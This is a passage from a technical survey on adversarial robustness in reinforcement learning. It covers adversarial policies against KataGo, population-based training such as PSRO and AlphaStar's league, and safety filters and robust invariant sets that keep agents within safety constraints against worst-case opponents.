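Most of this computing went into KataGo's original training. The first fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, which is 5% of the total but five times as much as all the retraining. The ninth adversary's 26% is harder to interpret, because its total and the defender's both include the 6,332 GPU-days used for earlier adversaries. In the ninth round alone, training it took 1,005 GPU-days.

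Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for retraining. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". This favours a developer who can update the agent after each new attack and can tolerate the failures that reveal it. It does not help a developer who has to freeze the agent before release, because attackers can then train against the final version. Retraining after a failure may also be inadequate for a safety rule that must never be broken.

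A further attack can also take much less compute than training an adversary from scratch, because the attacker can start from a strong adversary that someone has already published. The adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo took 9% as much compute to train as KataGo did, but most of that went into earlier versions of the adversary. Adapting the latest of these took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute.

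### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu suspected that convolutional networks caused the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the self-play transformer program mentioned earlier, which reached roughly the level of a top professional when it searched deeply.

The original cyclic adversary had never trained against the transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. That further training took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. The adversary also beat a convolutional network trained with similar settings, so the flaw it exploited was not specific to transformers.

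These results show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few layers would help, because the program failed even on small boards, where there is less to connect. On an 11-by-11 board, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black was winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

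### Why new attacks kept working

Convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the opponent shares the agent's blind spots and gives it little reason to explore.

Self-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues compared their hybrid with a purely convolutional network that had learned only from human games. That network still lost to the cyclic adversary in 70% of games that started from positions already containing a ring. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so both kinds of training may have provided too few examples of them.

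But the defender from the last of the nine rounds had trained on many rings. It may have generalised too narrowly, learning each version of the attack as a separate pattern. All nine adversaries used rings, varying the size, position and stones inside in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never played before. Two programs retrained in different ways therefore shared a weakness, as one would expect if each had learned particular patterns rather than the general principle.

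Alternatively, nine adversaries may have been too few to teach the general principle, or too alike, since each one started from the one before. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on adversarial training for humanoid robots, describes a related problem in which the attacker stops improving and the victim overfits to a weak opponent. This may have happened in the middle rounds.

Practice against several adversaries helped defenders resist an unfamiliar one, up to a point. Successive defenders never trained against the adversary that had been trained to beat the December 2023 KataGo, but they got better at resisting it until the fourth round and then stopped improving. This may be because the network could generalise no further, or because the later adversaries were weak.

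An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of independently trained adversaries a defender practises against while keeping the total number of practice games constant. If failures against held-out adversaries kept falling as the number of training adversaries rose, the defender had lacked variety in its opponents. If failures hardly changed, the problem would be how the network generalises. The researchers would also have to train new adversaries against each defender, because the held-out adversaries are fixed, however many there are.

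To test whether self-play leaves an agent with weaknesses that are hard to remove by retraining, researchers could train two agents with the same network and the same adversarial games. One would receive those games from the beginning and the other only after completing its self-play. If the second agent remained much easier to exploit, its earlier training would be the cause. The existing defences can't be used to test this, because both kinds of retraining started from an already strong KataGo.

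### From lost games to broken constraints

Retraining against known adversaries has the same basic problem when applied to safety constraints, because a list of known adversaries is still a fixed set of opponents. All of these experiments measured lost games, so it is unknown whether new adversaries would succeed as often against safety constraints as they did in Go.

A safety limit can also be much stricter than the standard for a good defence in Go. If each loss were a violation and the limit were 1% of games, the fresh adversary that won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits would still have caused four times as many violations as allowed. Defenders that lose a few percent of their games to familiar adversaries would also fail.

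When training mixes adversarial games with ordinary ones, an agent can also meet a limit on its average cost while exceeding that limit against the adversary. Suppose that in 18% of training episodes the agent at the junction meets a driver who always rushes, and in the rest it meets one who rushes 4% of the time. If it can't tell them apart, it faces a rush about 21% of the time. With a limit of 0.05 on its average cost, it learns to enter about 23% of the time. Its cost against the driver who always rushes is then 0.23, more than four times the limit. To prevent this, the developer would have to apply the limit to each driver separately.

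The adversary also needs to be trained to cause safety violations. In the hold-or-back-off game, an adversary trained to win never plays the move that causes the violation, so retraining against it would teach the agent nothing about safety. *Keep on Going* instead rewards its attacker both for causing the robot's safety failures and for lowering the robot's return.

Go is unusually well suited to retraining in one respect, because perfect play leaves an opponent nothing to exploit. Under a safety constraint there may be no such policy, since an opponent may be able to cause some harm whatever the policy does. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly for this reason, noting that in driving even the best policy may be exploitable.

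A safety constraint may be easier to defend in another respect. The agent at the junction can stay within its limit against every kind of dangerous driver by entering no more than 5% of the time, so it does not have to recognise each kind. Retraining against a single driver who always rushes would be enough to teach it this, provided the limit applied to that driver separately. KataGo has no such cautious policy available. But the agent loses most of its reward by being this cautious, and a developer who reported only the fall in violations could mistake an agent that had almost stopped entering for one that had learned to enter safely.

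## Training against a population of opponents

Each of the nine rounds of Go retraining produced an adversary that started from the previous one, and all nine used rings. Population-based training instead trains the agent against many opponents that are learning at the same time. This is meant to expose different weaknesses, so that the agent cannot do well by preparing for just one opponent.

### When one adversary is not enough

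*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how training with a single adversary can go wrong. A robot is learning to walk east while an adversary produces a wind from the north or the south. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for leaning into the wind, 0 for leaning the wrong way, and 0.6 for walking cautiously in either wind.

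If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and earns 1. It looks robust because it withstands an opponent that trained to topple it, but a south wind would knock it over. The adversary would do better to blow from the south, but it may never discover this by making small changes to its policy. If it does, the robot can learn to lean south, and the two may keep switching forever. With two adversaries, one on each side, leaning either way earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot does best by walking cautiously.

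The robot has to prepare for a steady wind without knowing its direction. Drawing one of several adversaries at random for each episode creates this condition. Adding randomness to a single adversary's pushes does not, because pushes from the north and south then cancel out over an episode.

Researchers can detect a pairing of this kind by training several pairs separately and then swapping partners. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) did this in Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with light beams. On the easiest map, the players' combined score fell from 30.4 with their training partners to 20.0 with players from other pairs, a loss of 34%. On the hardest map the loss was 72%. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-gathering game, where players have little need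 to respond to each other. The Laser Tag losses show that the players had specialised in their partners, but a lower combined score doesn't show which player did worse.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents against adversaries, then tested them against adversaries from other training runs. The agents controlled three simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversary added its own signal to the robot's motor commands, with at most a quarter of the agent's strength, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries generally did well against both their own and those from other runs.

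This comparison has two weaknesses. The score for a three-adversary run is an average over all three, which could hide one that does serious damage. The total amount of training was also fixed, so each of the three adversaries got about a third as much training as a lone adversary and may have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues also note that the adversaries may have been weak, and they address this with tests that involve no adversary. The table shows the average reward when they changed the friction on different parts of the robot's body.

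| Robot | No adversary in training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population helped Hopper a lot, Half-Cheetah somewhat and Ant hardly at all. Training with random changes to mass and friction, and no adversary, did slightly better than any population for Hopper and clearly better for Ant, but much worse for Half-Cheetah. In another test on Hopper, with up to eleven adversaries, robustness peaked at three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that larger populations left each adversary with too little training, but they didn't test this.

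### Adding one best response at a time

Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting points to make their adversaries different. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, instead adds opponents deliberately. Each player keeps a growing list of policies, and every round has four steps:

1. Play the listed policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
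2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning a probability of playing each policy on its list.
3. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the other player's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the lists and start again.

If the mixture in the second step is always the latest policy alone, each player keeps replying to its opponent's last reply, which leads to cycles. If the mixture gives every past policy equal weight, the method becomes the averaged self-play described earlier for rock-paper-scissors. A common choice of mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to the policies in the table.

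The table shows the steps of this version in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Both players start with a policy that always plays rock.

| Policies on the list | Equilibrium mixture | New best response | Loss to that response | Lowest worst-case loss of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | always rock | paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
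| Rock, paper, scissors | one third each | none gains anything | 0 | 0 |

In the second round the method chooses paper alone, because paper beats rock and nothing on the list beats paper. Scissors then beats it every time, so it is as exploitable as it was at the start. But if a player with the same two policies played rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, no opponent could gain more than 1/3 per game on average. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, call the lowest exploitability that any mix of a population's policies can achieve the population exploitability. They prove that under PSRO it never rises, and that in a finite game with exact best responses it reaches zero after finitely many rounds.

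That guarantee can take a lot of training to obtain. Rock-paper-scissors needs every strategy on the list, and Lanctot and colleagues note that other games may too. Each best response is also a full reinforcement learning task. To save time, they trained a fixed number of levels in parallel, with each level responding to the levels below. On the hardest Laser Tag map, the loss from swapping partners fell from 72% to 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten.

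Doing well against a range of fixed opponents is also different from being hard to exploit. In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version won more from a set of fixed players than an agent trained by averaged self-play did, but the self-play agent was less exploitable.

A larger comparison is less favourable to PSRO. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made 7,000 training runs of seven algorithms on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games were small enough for them to compute exploitability exactly. Ordinary self-play with standard methods did best when training encouraged the policies to stay fairly random. PSRO did badly in three of the games and succeeded only occasionally in a fourth.

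Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability was still falling. That limit disadvantages PSRO, which has to train a new policy in each round. Still, the comparison shows that training against a population does not automatically make an agent less exploitable than well-tuned self-play does.

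### The exploiters in AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of opponents is the league used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the league. StarCraft players choose one of three races with different units and buildings, and the league had one main agent for each race. The main agents had to beat every other agent in the league, and nine other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses.

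Three of these were main exploiters, which trained only against the main agents. When a main exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it trained partly against older versions of the main agents, which were easier to beat. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy of it as a future opponent. The league then reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained on human games, and trained it again to find another weakness.

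The other six were league exploiters, which trained against every stored player and looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They returned to the starting point only a quarter of the time. The league stored almost 900 players over 44 days.

A main agent that practised equally against 900 players would seldom meet the one that could beat it. The league therefore chose stored opponents by how hard they were. If $x_B$ is the share of games that the agent wins against opponent $B$, it meets that opponent with probability

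$$P(B)=\frac{(1-x_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^k},$$

where a larger $k$ puts more weight on difficult opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 opponents 99% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. With equal weights it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games, but with $k=1$ it does so in 48%. Half of a main agent's games used a rule of this kind, 35% were self-play, and the remaining 15% were mostly against past exploiters and players it had forgotten how to beat.

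DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player train by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else. The exploiters were specialists. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone. A league that kept only its strongest all-round players would have discarded many exploiters, just as a Go tournament would have eliminated the cyclic adversary.

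To measure how much the exploiters helped, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with one race. The main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. But these ratings probably favoured agents that had trained against league exploiters, because the opponents used to calculate them included 20 league exploiters from a full league.

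The final version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues say that its games, played under anonymous accounts, do not directly measure how exploitable it would be if people could play it repeatedly. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen (Garisto, 2019). The natural test would have been to freeze the final agents and train a new exploiter against them, but the developers did not do this.

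### Training new attackers against the result

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) did run that test in two much simpler games. They point out that the adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' swap test had trained against other agents, so none had learned to exploit the agent being tested.

Their method alternates between training one agent against $n$ fixed opponents and training those opponents against the fixed agent. The opponents differ only in their random starting points. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent. This avoids the shortage of experience that Vinitsky and colleagues suspected, but makes the total number of training steps $n+1$ times the agent's own.

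They then froze each agent after 25 million steps and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million. For each setting they trained five agents and attacked each one three times.

The first game was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, with populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Adversaries needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to start beating agents trained by self-play, and nearly twice as many to start beating agents trained against 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attack longer, though the results were noisy and the gains became smaller. The adversaries eventually beat the population-trained agents too.

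Adversaries trained against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, which made the self-play agents look more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable training of the adversaries. That instability would not protect a real system, because an attacker can save the best version of an adversary and use it.

In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching the defender. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversary until they let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which an ideal player would ignore. An adversary playing the defender then scored almost twice as much against a self-play aggressor as a normal defender did.

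Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. Adversaries then needed at least 25 million training steps, as many as the aggressor had trained for, to do better than the aggressor's training opponents. Even after 50 million steps, the attack was not very strong. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows much more variation.

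Using two opponents triples the defender's training in Simple Push, while using 80 in Laser Tag raises it from 25 million steps to about 2 billion. An attacker in Laser Tag therefore needs at most 2.5% as many steps as the defender used, compared with up to 60% against a self-play agent. Tseng and colleagues proposed measuring robustness in Go by attacker compute as a share of defender compute. By that measure, the population of 80 made the Laser Tag agent less robust, although it made the attacker's task harder in absolute terms.

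Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, because developers usually have more computing power than attackers and can limit how often outsiders query a system. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat their agents more easily. Their experiments show that training against a population can delay a new attacker in small games, but not how many opponents a complex task would require. The experiments measured only lost games, so they don't show whether this training would keep an agent within a safety limit.

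### Number, diversity and coverage

A large population is useful only if its members do different things. *DriveZero* (2026) trained a driving policy on roads where the same policy also controlled up to ten other cars. This gave no consistent advantage over controlling a single car, even with twice as many training updates. Copies of a policy tend to act alike, so they may create few situations that the policy doesn't already create by itself.

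Opponents that start out different may not stay useful either. Martin and Sandholm trained groups of opponents in which only the most successful one learned at each step. In some games the same opponent was the most successful at every step, so the others never learned and the group was no better than a single adversary. They fixed this by letting every opponent learn, with more weight on the better ones.

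PSRO can also add the same policy twice. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that if a mixture has only one best response, every sufficiently similar mixture has the same one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best reply to a player who chooses rock 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20% of the time, and it remains the best reply at 60%, 25% and 15%. The paper's method starts from mixtures that are far apart, to make different responses more likely.

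Rewarding policies for being different does not reliably help, because the benefit depends on how difference is measured. Many methods compare policies by their results against the current opponents and favour a wider range of results. Yao and colleagues prove that widening this range is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability. A policy can produce an unusual result by losing on purpose. Yao and colleagues instead reward a new policy for choosing actions that no mixture of the existing policies would reproduce.

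Safety also requires coverage, meaning that the population includes the strategies that would make the agent break its constraint. A diverse population can lack coverage, because eighty opponents could each win in a different way without ever causing a violation. Win rates can also hide a gap in coverage, because the agent may break its constraint far more often against one opponent than against another with the same win rate.

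### A population that never tests the constraint

The hold-or-back-off game shows how this can happen. Against an agent that holds, B is the only move that causes a safety cost, but playing it reduces the opponent's reward by 0.3. In a population of 80 opponents rewarded for winning, all 80 will therefore learn to play A. The agent learns to hold every time, and its safety cost in training is zero, but its worst-case violation is 0.95.

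Putting B in the population at the start does not help if the training method favours successful opponents. PSRO gives B no weight in its equilibrium mixture once A is on the list. The league's formula also gives B no weight, because an agent that holds always beats an opponent that plays B. This weighting is right if the aim is to win, but it means the agent no longer trains against the only opponent that tests the constraint.

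Now suppose that 8 of the 80 opponents earn reward for causing safety cost, not for winning. These eight play B whenever the agent might hold. The agent meets all 80 equally often and can't tell them apart, and the cost limit is 0.05.

| Population and limit | Agent holds | Average cost in training | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 rewarded for winning | 100% of the time | 0 | 1 |
| 8 rewarded for safety cost, limit on the average | 50% of the time | 0.05 | 0.5 |
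| 8 rewarded for safety cost, limit on each opponent | 5% of the time | 0.005 | 0.05 |

As at the junction, limiting the average safety cost across opponents is not enough, and each opponent needs its own limit. A single opponent rewarded for raising the safety cost would then be enough.

Real attackers may want both to win and to cause harm. A developer can represent them by giving each opponent a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the reward

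$$(1-w)\times\text{score}+w\times\text{safety cost caused to the agent}.$$

In this game, an opponent plays B only if $w$ is above $0.3/1.3$, or about 0.23. If all the weights were between 0 and 0.2, the opponents would have different motives but none would test the constraint. Since the developer won't know the threshold in advance, some opponents should have a weight of 1.

Opponents rewarded only for causing harm can bring back the problem of ramming. If such an opponent can cause a violation whatever the agent does, the agent cannot meet a separate limit for that opponent. Training with a penalty multiplier would keep raising the penalty until the agent gave up on its task. The developer would have to restrict those opponents or reward them only for harm the agent could have avoided.

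An earlier method for self-driving cars, Adversarially Robust Control, comes close to this. As Czempin and Gleave describe it, researchers trained a driving policy together with a group of adversarial cars that learned to cause collisions, and limited the adversaries to collisions the policy could have prevented. They also penalised the policy for moving too far from its original imitation of human driving, so that it would still cope with ordinary traffic. The adversaries were a population rewarded for causing a safety failure, although collisions are a narrower target than a general limit on safety cost.

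Recent work has most of the necessary parts but does not appear to combine them. *AED* (2025) describes separate groups of adversarial cars for different kinds of accident, such as rear-end collisions and collisions during a left or right lane change. A language model helps generate the different kinds. *AED* is probably the closest recent match to a population designed for coverage, but it is meant to find failures in finished driving policies, not to train better ones.

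Other researchers train the driver but use only one adversary. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), one adversary and one driving agent learn alternately in a left-turn scenario. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) uses a single generator of dangerous traffic whose objective is to lower the driver's overall reward, which may not be the same as causing a collision.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) describes another approach, GIGAFLOW, in which simulated drivers train together with different reward weights, including different penalties for crashing. This produces some variety, from cautious drivers to reckless ones. But even a driver that isn't penalised for crashing has no reason to learn the manoeuvres that cause crashes.

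## Constraints enforced against every opponent

Even a large population of opponents is only a sample of those the agent could meet. An alternative is to treat safety as a zero-sum game against an imagined opponent whose only goal is to make the agent break its rule, and to keep the agent in states where it can win that game. The rule must then hold at every step, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. At the junction, an agent that enters 5% of the time stays within its cost limit but sometimes crashes, so only an agent that always waits would satisfy the stricter requirement.

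### The safe set and the filter

A robot is sliding towards the edge of a platform. At each step, the robot can cut its speed by up to 2, and an opponent can shove it to add up to 1. The robot then moves a distance equal to its new speed. If it starts 2 units from the edge at a speed of 3 and nobody shoves it, it can slow to 1 and then stop with 1 unit to spare. If the opponent shoves as hard as possible at every step, the robot can slow only to 2 and then to 1, and it goes over the edge. At the start, the robot was still on the platform, but it could no longer guarantee that it would stay there.

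A robust invariant set leaves out states like this. Every state in the set satisfies the safety rule, and in each one the agent has an action that keeps it in the set whatever the opponent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* explains that some opponent can force a violation from any state outside the largest such set.

To find the set, let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $s$ breaks the rule, such as the distance to the edge. Let $f(s,a,b)$ be the state that follows when the agent does $a$ and the opponent does $b$. The safety value $G(s)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent plays as safely as possible and the opponent does its worst:

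$$G(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a\min_b\,G\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the current margin, and the second is the best margin the agent can guarantee from the next step onwards. The largest robust invariant set is the set of states where $G(s)\ge 0$. In the worst case, the sliding robot at distance $x$ and speed $v\ge 1$ travels $(v-1)+(v-2)+\dots+1$ units before it stops, so $G=x-v(v-1)/2$. In the position above, $G=2-3=-1$.

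The equation lets the opponent choose after seeing the agent's action. In the left-or-right game, this advantage doubled the expected cost because the agent could no longer protect itself by tossing a coin. This advantage makes no difference when a rule must never be broken, because if every action fails against some reply, choosing at random still leaves a chance of failure.

A safety filter uses the safety value during play. The agent's policy proposes an action, and the filter computes the lowest safety value the opponent could cause in response. If that value is zero or more, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes a fallback, usually the action with the best worst case. Suppose the sliding robot is 5 units from the edge with a speed of 2, and its policy proposes to keep that speed. A shove would leave it 2 units from the edge with a speed of 3, the losing position above,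 so the filter brakes. It would have allowed the robot to slow down by 1, because the safety value would be 2 even after a shove.

This argument does not depend on the opponent's policy. An adaptive opponent still has to choose some action at each step, and the safety value already accounts for the worst one. If the value is correct, studying the agent does not help an opponent cause a violation.

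### Learning the safety value

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that exact numerical methods can handle only five or six state variables. A four-legged robot has dozens, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the safety value.

The recursive equation is awkward to learn from because it has many solutions. A value of −100 in every state satisfies it, for example, as long as no margin is lower than that. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* therefore mixes in some of the present margin:

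$$G_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a\min_b\,G_\gamma\big(f(s,a,b)\big)\Big\}.$$

For any $\gamma$ below 1 this has a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The paper's method, dual policy iteration, improves a safety policy and a task policy together. In each round, it evaluates the safety policy against the worst opponent for that policy, then switches to the action with the best worst case in each state. The states that this policy can keep safe form a provisional safe set. The task policy maximises worst-case reward inside this set, using only actions that keep the state there, and copies the safety policy outside it. The provisional set never shrinks, and both policies converge to the best possible ones. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, deterministic transitions, and exact policy evaluation in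 every round.

The practical version, DRAC, replaces all of this with neural networks and loses the proof. In tests on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, it stayed safe with no adversary, against one that attacked safety and against one that attacked reward. An agent trained with the usual multiplier method was safe only when there was no adversary. But both adversaries came from DRAC's own training, so DRAC had trained against them and the other agents had not. The best evidence of safety against a new opponent comes from a simpler version of DRAC, which trained only against the safety adversary and also stayed safe against the reward adversary. However, the reward adversary was not trying to cause violations.

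MAGICS addresses a different problem: during training, a controller and an adversary often cycle through policies without settling. In MAGICS, the adversary learns faster than the controller, so the adversary stays close to a best response. Updates to the critic, the network that estimates the safety value, also account for how the controller and adversary will change in response. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that this training converges if it starts close enough to a local solution, where neither side can gain by changing its policy slightly. Because the solution is only local, a very different adversary might still succeed.

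One tournament shows why it is risky to judge a controller by its results against the adversary it trained with. The task was to keep a pendulum upright while an adversary pushed it. A MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against its training adversary, the easiest of the three it faced, but 67.4% against one from a simplified version of the method. It still did better than the baseline controller, which won between 53% and 60%.

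Wang, Hu and colleagues then trained a filter to stop a four-legged robot from falling while someone tugged at it. In simulation, the tugs reached at most 50 newtons. On the real robot, the filter kept it upright for the whole 25-second test, through tugs that peaked above 120 newtons, while the previous best method failed at a lower force. They describe one run for each method, and a person cannot pull exactly the same way twice. The theory also gives no guarantee for tugs above 50 newtons.

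### The touchdown robots

Wu and colleagues used MAGICS to build the filter for their robots, which race to reach each other's end of a small field. They first trained a fallback policy only to stay upright, inside the field and clear of the other robot, against an adversary that only tried to make it fail.

They then trained a task policy by self-play with the finished filter in place, using past versions of the policy as some of the opponents. The filter searches for the action closest to the proposed one among those the critic rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The task policy receives only the results of the corrected actions, so it can learn to avoid proposing actions that the filter will override.

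The study compared this method with four others. One ended each training episode at the first violation, one subtracted a penalty from the reward, and two limited expected cost, one with a multiplier and the other with a method called CPO. Each of the four competed both as trained and with the same filter added after training. The table gives averages from simulated tournaments in two games. In one game both robots try to score, and in the other one robot attacks while the other defends.

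| Method | Race: games won | Race: games without a violation | Attack and defence: games won | Attack and defence: games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter used in training | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty in reward | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
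| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Multiplier | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| The same, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

Adding the filter to a trained policy usually made it safer. In the attack-and-defence game, it also lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and kept proposing actions that it overrode.

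Even the best method broke a rule in about one game in ten, whereas a perfect filter would allow no violations. By definition, this figure also includes collisions that the other robot caused. It is an average over all opponents, so the rate against the most dangerous one was probably higher.

No opponent in the tournament had trained against the finished policy. The strongest opponent had a net win rate of 0.11 against the new method and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. This shows that the new method was harder to beat than the others for opponents that had not trained against it.

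In trials against a person, the robot with the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and held its line in seven of ten defences, with three violations across the twenty trials. The next best robot scored in five attacks and held its line in six defences, with six violations. The filtered robot probably did not succeed because the person played less hard against it, since the person's average peak speed was higher against it than against any other robot. CPO had no violations in defence, but only because it wandered across the field without challenging the attacker.

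Wu and colleagues also prove a theorem about perfect filters, which block exactly the actions that could lead out of the safe set. If both players have one, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among players who use only safe actions. The theorem does not cover opponents who take risks. An opponent that rushes into a gap that might close could win more often than a careful one, although a perfect filter would still keep the robot from breaking its own rules.

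### Where the guarantee can fail

A filter can fail if its model of how the world responds is wrong. Suppose the platform is wet and the sliding robot can cut its speed by only 1 per step. A shove then cancels the braking completely, and a robot 5 units from the edge with a speed of 2 goes over on the third step, even though the filter designed for a dry platform gave that position a safety value of 4.

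In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) measured this kind of error in a simulated car whose true safe set they could calculate. The filters learned the car's dynamics from images while hidden disturbances pushed the car off course. A filter that relied on average predictions treated 33.7% of the unsafe states as safe and let the car fail in 21.8% of runs. For a filter trained against the worst plausible predictions, these rates were 6.6% and 2.1%. With a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

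Seo and Bajcsy used recorded runs to decide which predictions were plausible, and their statistical guarantee assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. That assumption is reasonable for friction or an unknown weight, but much less reasonable for an opponent that adapts, because it tries to create situations the recordings do not contain.

The list of opponent actions must also be complete. If the opponent can add 2 to the sliding robot's speed instead of 1, the robot goes over the edge, as it did on the wet platform. An adaptive opponent has an incentive to look for actions the designer left out. The touchdown filter was trained in simulated matches between robots, and the person in the trials used strategies that had not come up in training. Designers can add actions to the list, but each one may shrink the safe set.

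The learned safety value may be wrong even with the right dynamics and a complete list. Training relies on a learned adversary to find the opponent's worst reply, and if the adversary misses it, the value comes out too high. The method was meant to replace sampling, but it still depends on how good one trained opponent is. The finished critic is also a fixed network, so an opponent could search for positions it misjudges, much as the cyclic adversary did with KataGo's estimates of who was winning.

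The factor $\gamma$ adds an error that always makes states look safer than they are. Suppose the margin is 1 until a failure and −1 afterwards, which is how Seo and Bajcsy label states in their car experiment. A state from which failure is unavoidable but still $k$ steps away then has value $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.95$ this is positive when the failure is 14 or more steps away, and with $\gamma=0.99$ when it is 69 or more. The filter intervenes only when the value turns negative, and by then the agent can no longer avoid the failure.

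Finally, there may be no safe set. If the opponent can add 3 to the sliding robot's speed, the robot will eventually go over from any starting distance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* assumes that at least one safe state exists, and the theorem of Wu and colleagues applies only to games that start inside the safe set. Two robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres may not always be able to dodge each other. In other cases, a safe set exists but is almost useless. At the junction, for example, staying in the safe set means earning 0.2 forever.

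### What an agent can guarantee while it learns

An agent that does not know the dynamics must learn them during play, so it cannot avoid every violation. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proves a limit on the total violation for zero-sum Markov games with a finite number of states. The algorithm initially assumes that every action is safe. It records which states have followed each pair of actions, then works backwards from states that appear unsafe. An earlier state also counts as unsafe if, for every action of the agent, the opponent has a reply that could lead to an unsafe state.

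With $S$ states, $A$ actions for the agent, $B$ for the opponent and $H$ steps per episode, the total violation after $T$ steps is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2ABH^2 .$$

The average violation per step therefore shrinks towards zero. Unlike the bound for RHC-UCRL, this one holds for whatever opponent the agent actually meets.

The second term comes from surprises, when play moves to a state that the agent had not seen follow the players' actions. Each surprise can happen only once, but with 100 states, 5 actions for each player and 20 steps per episode, there are up to 5 million possible surprises, and the second term is 100 million. Each step adds at most 1 to the total violation, so the bound is uninformative for about the first 100 million steps. Xiong and colleagues' experiments involve only a single agent.

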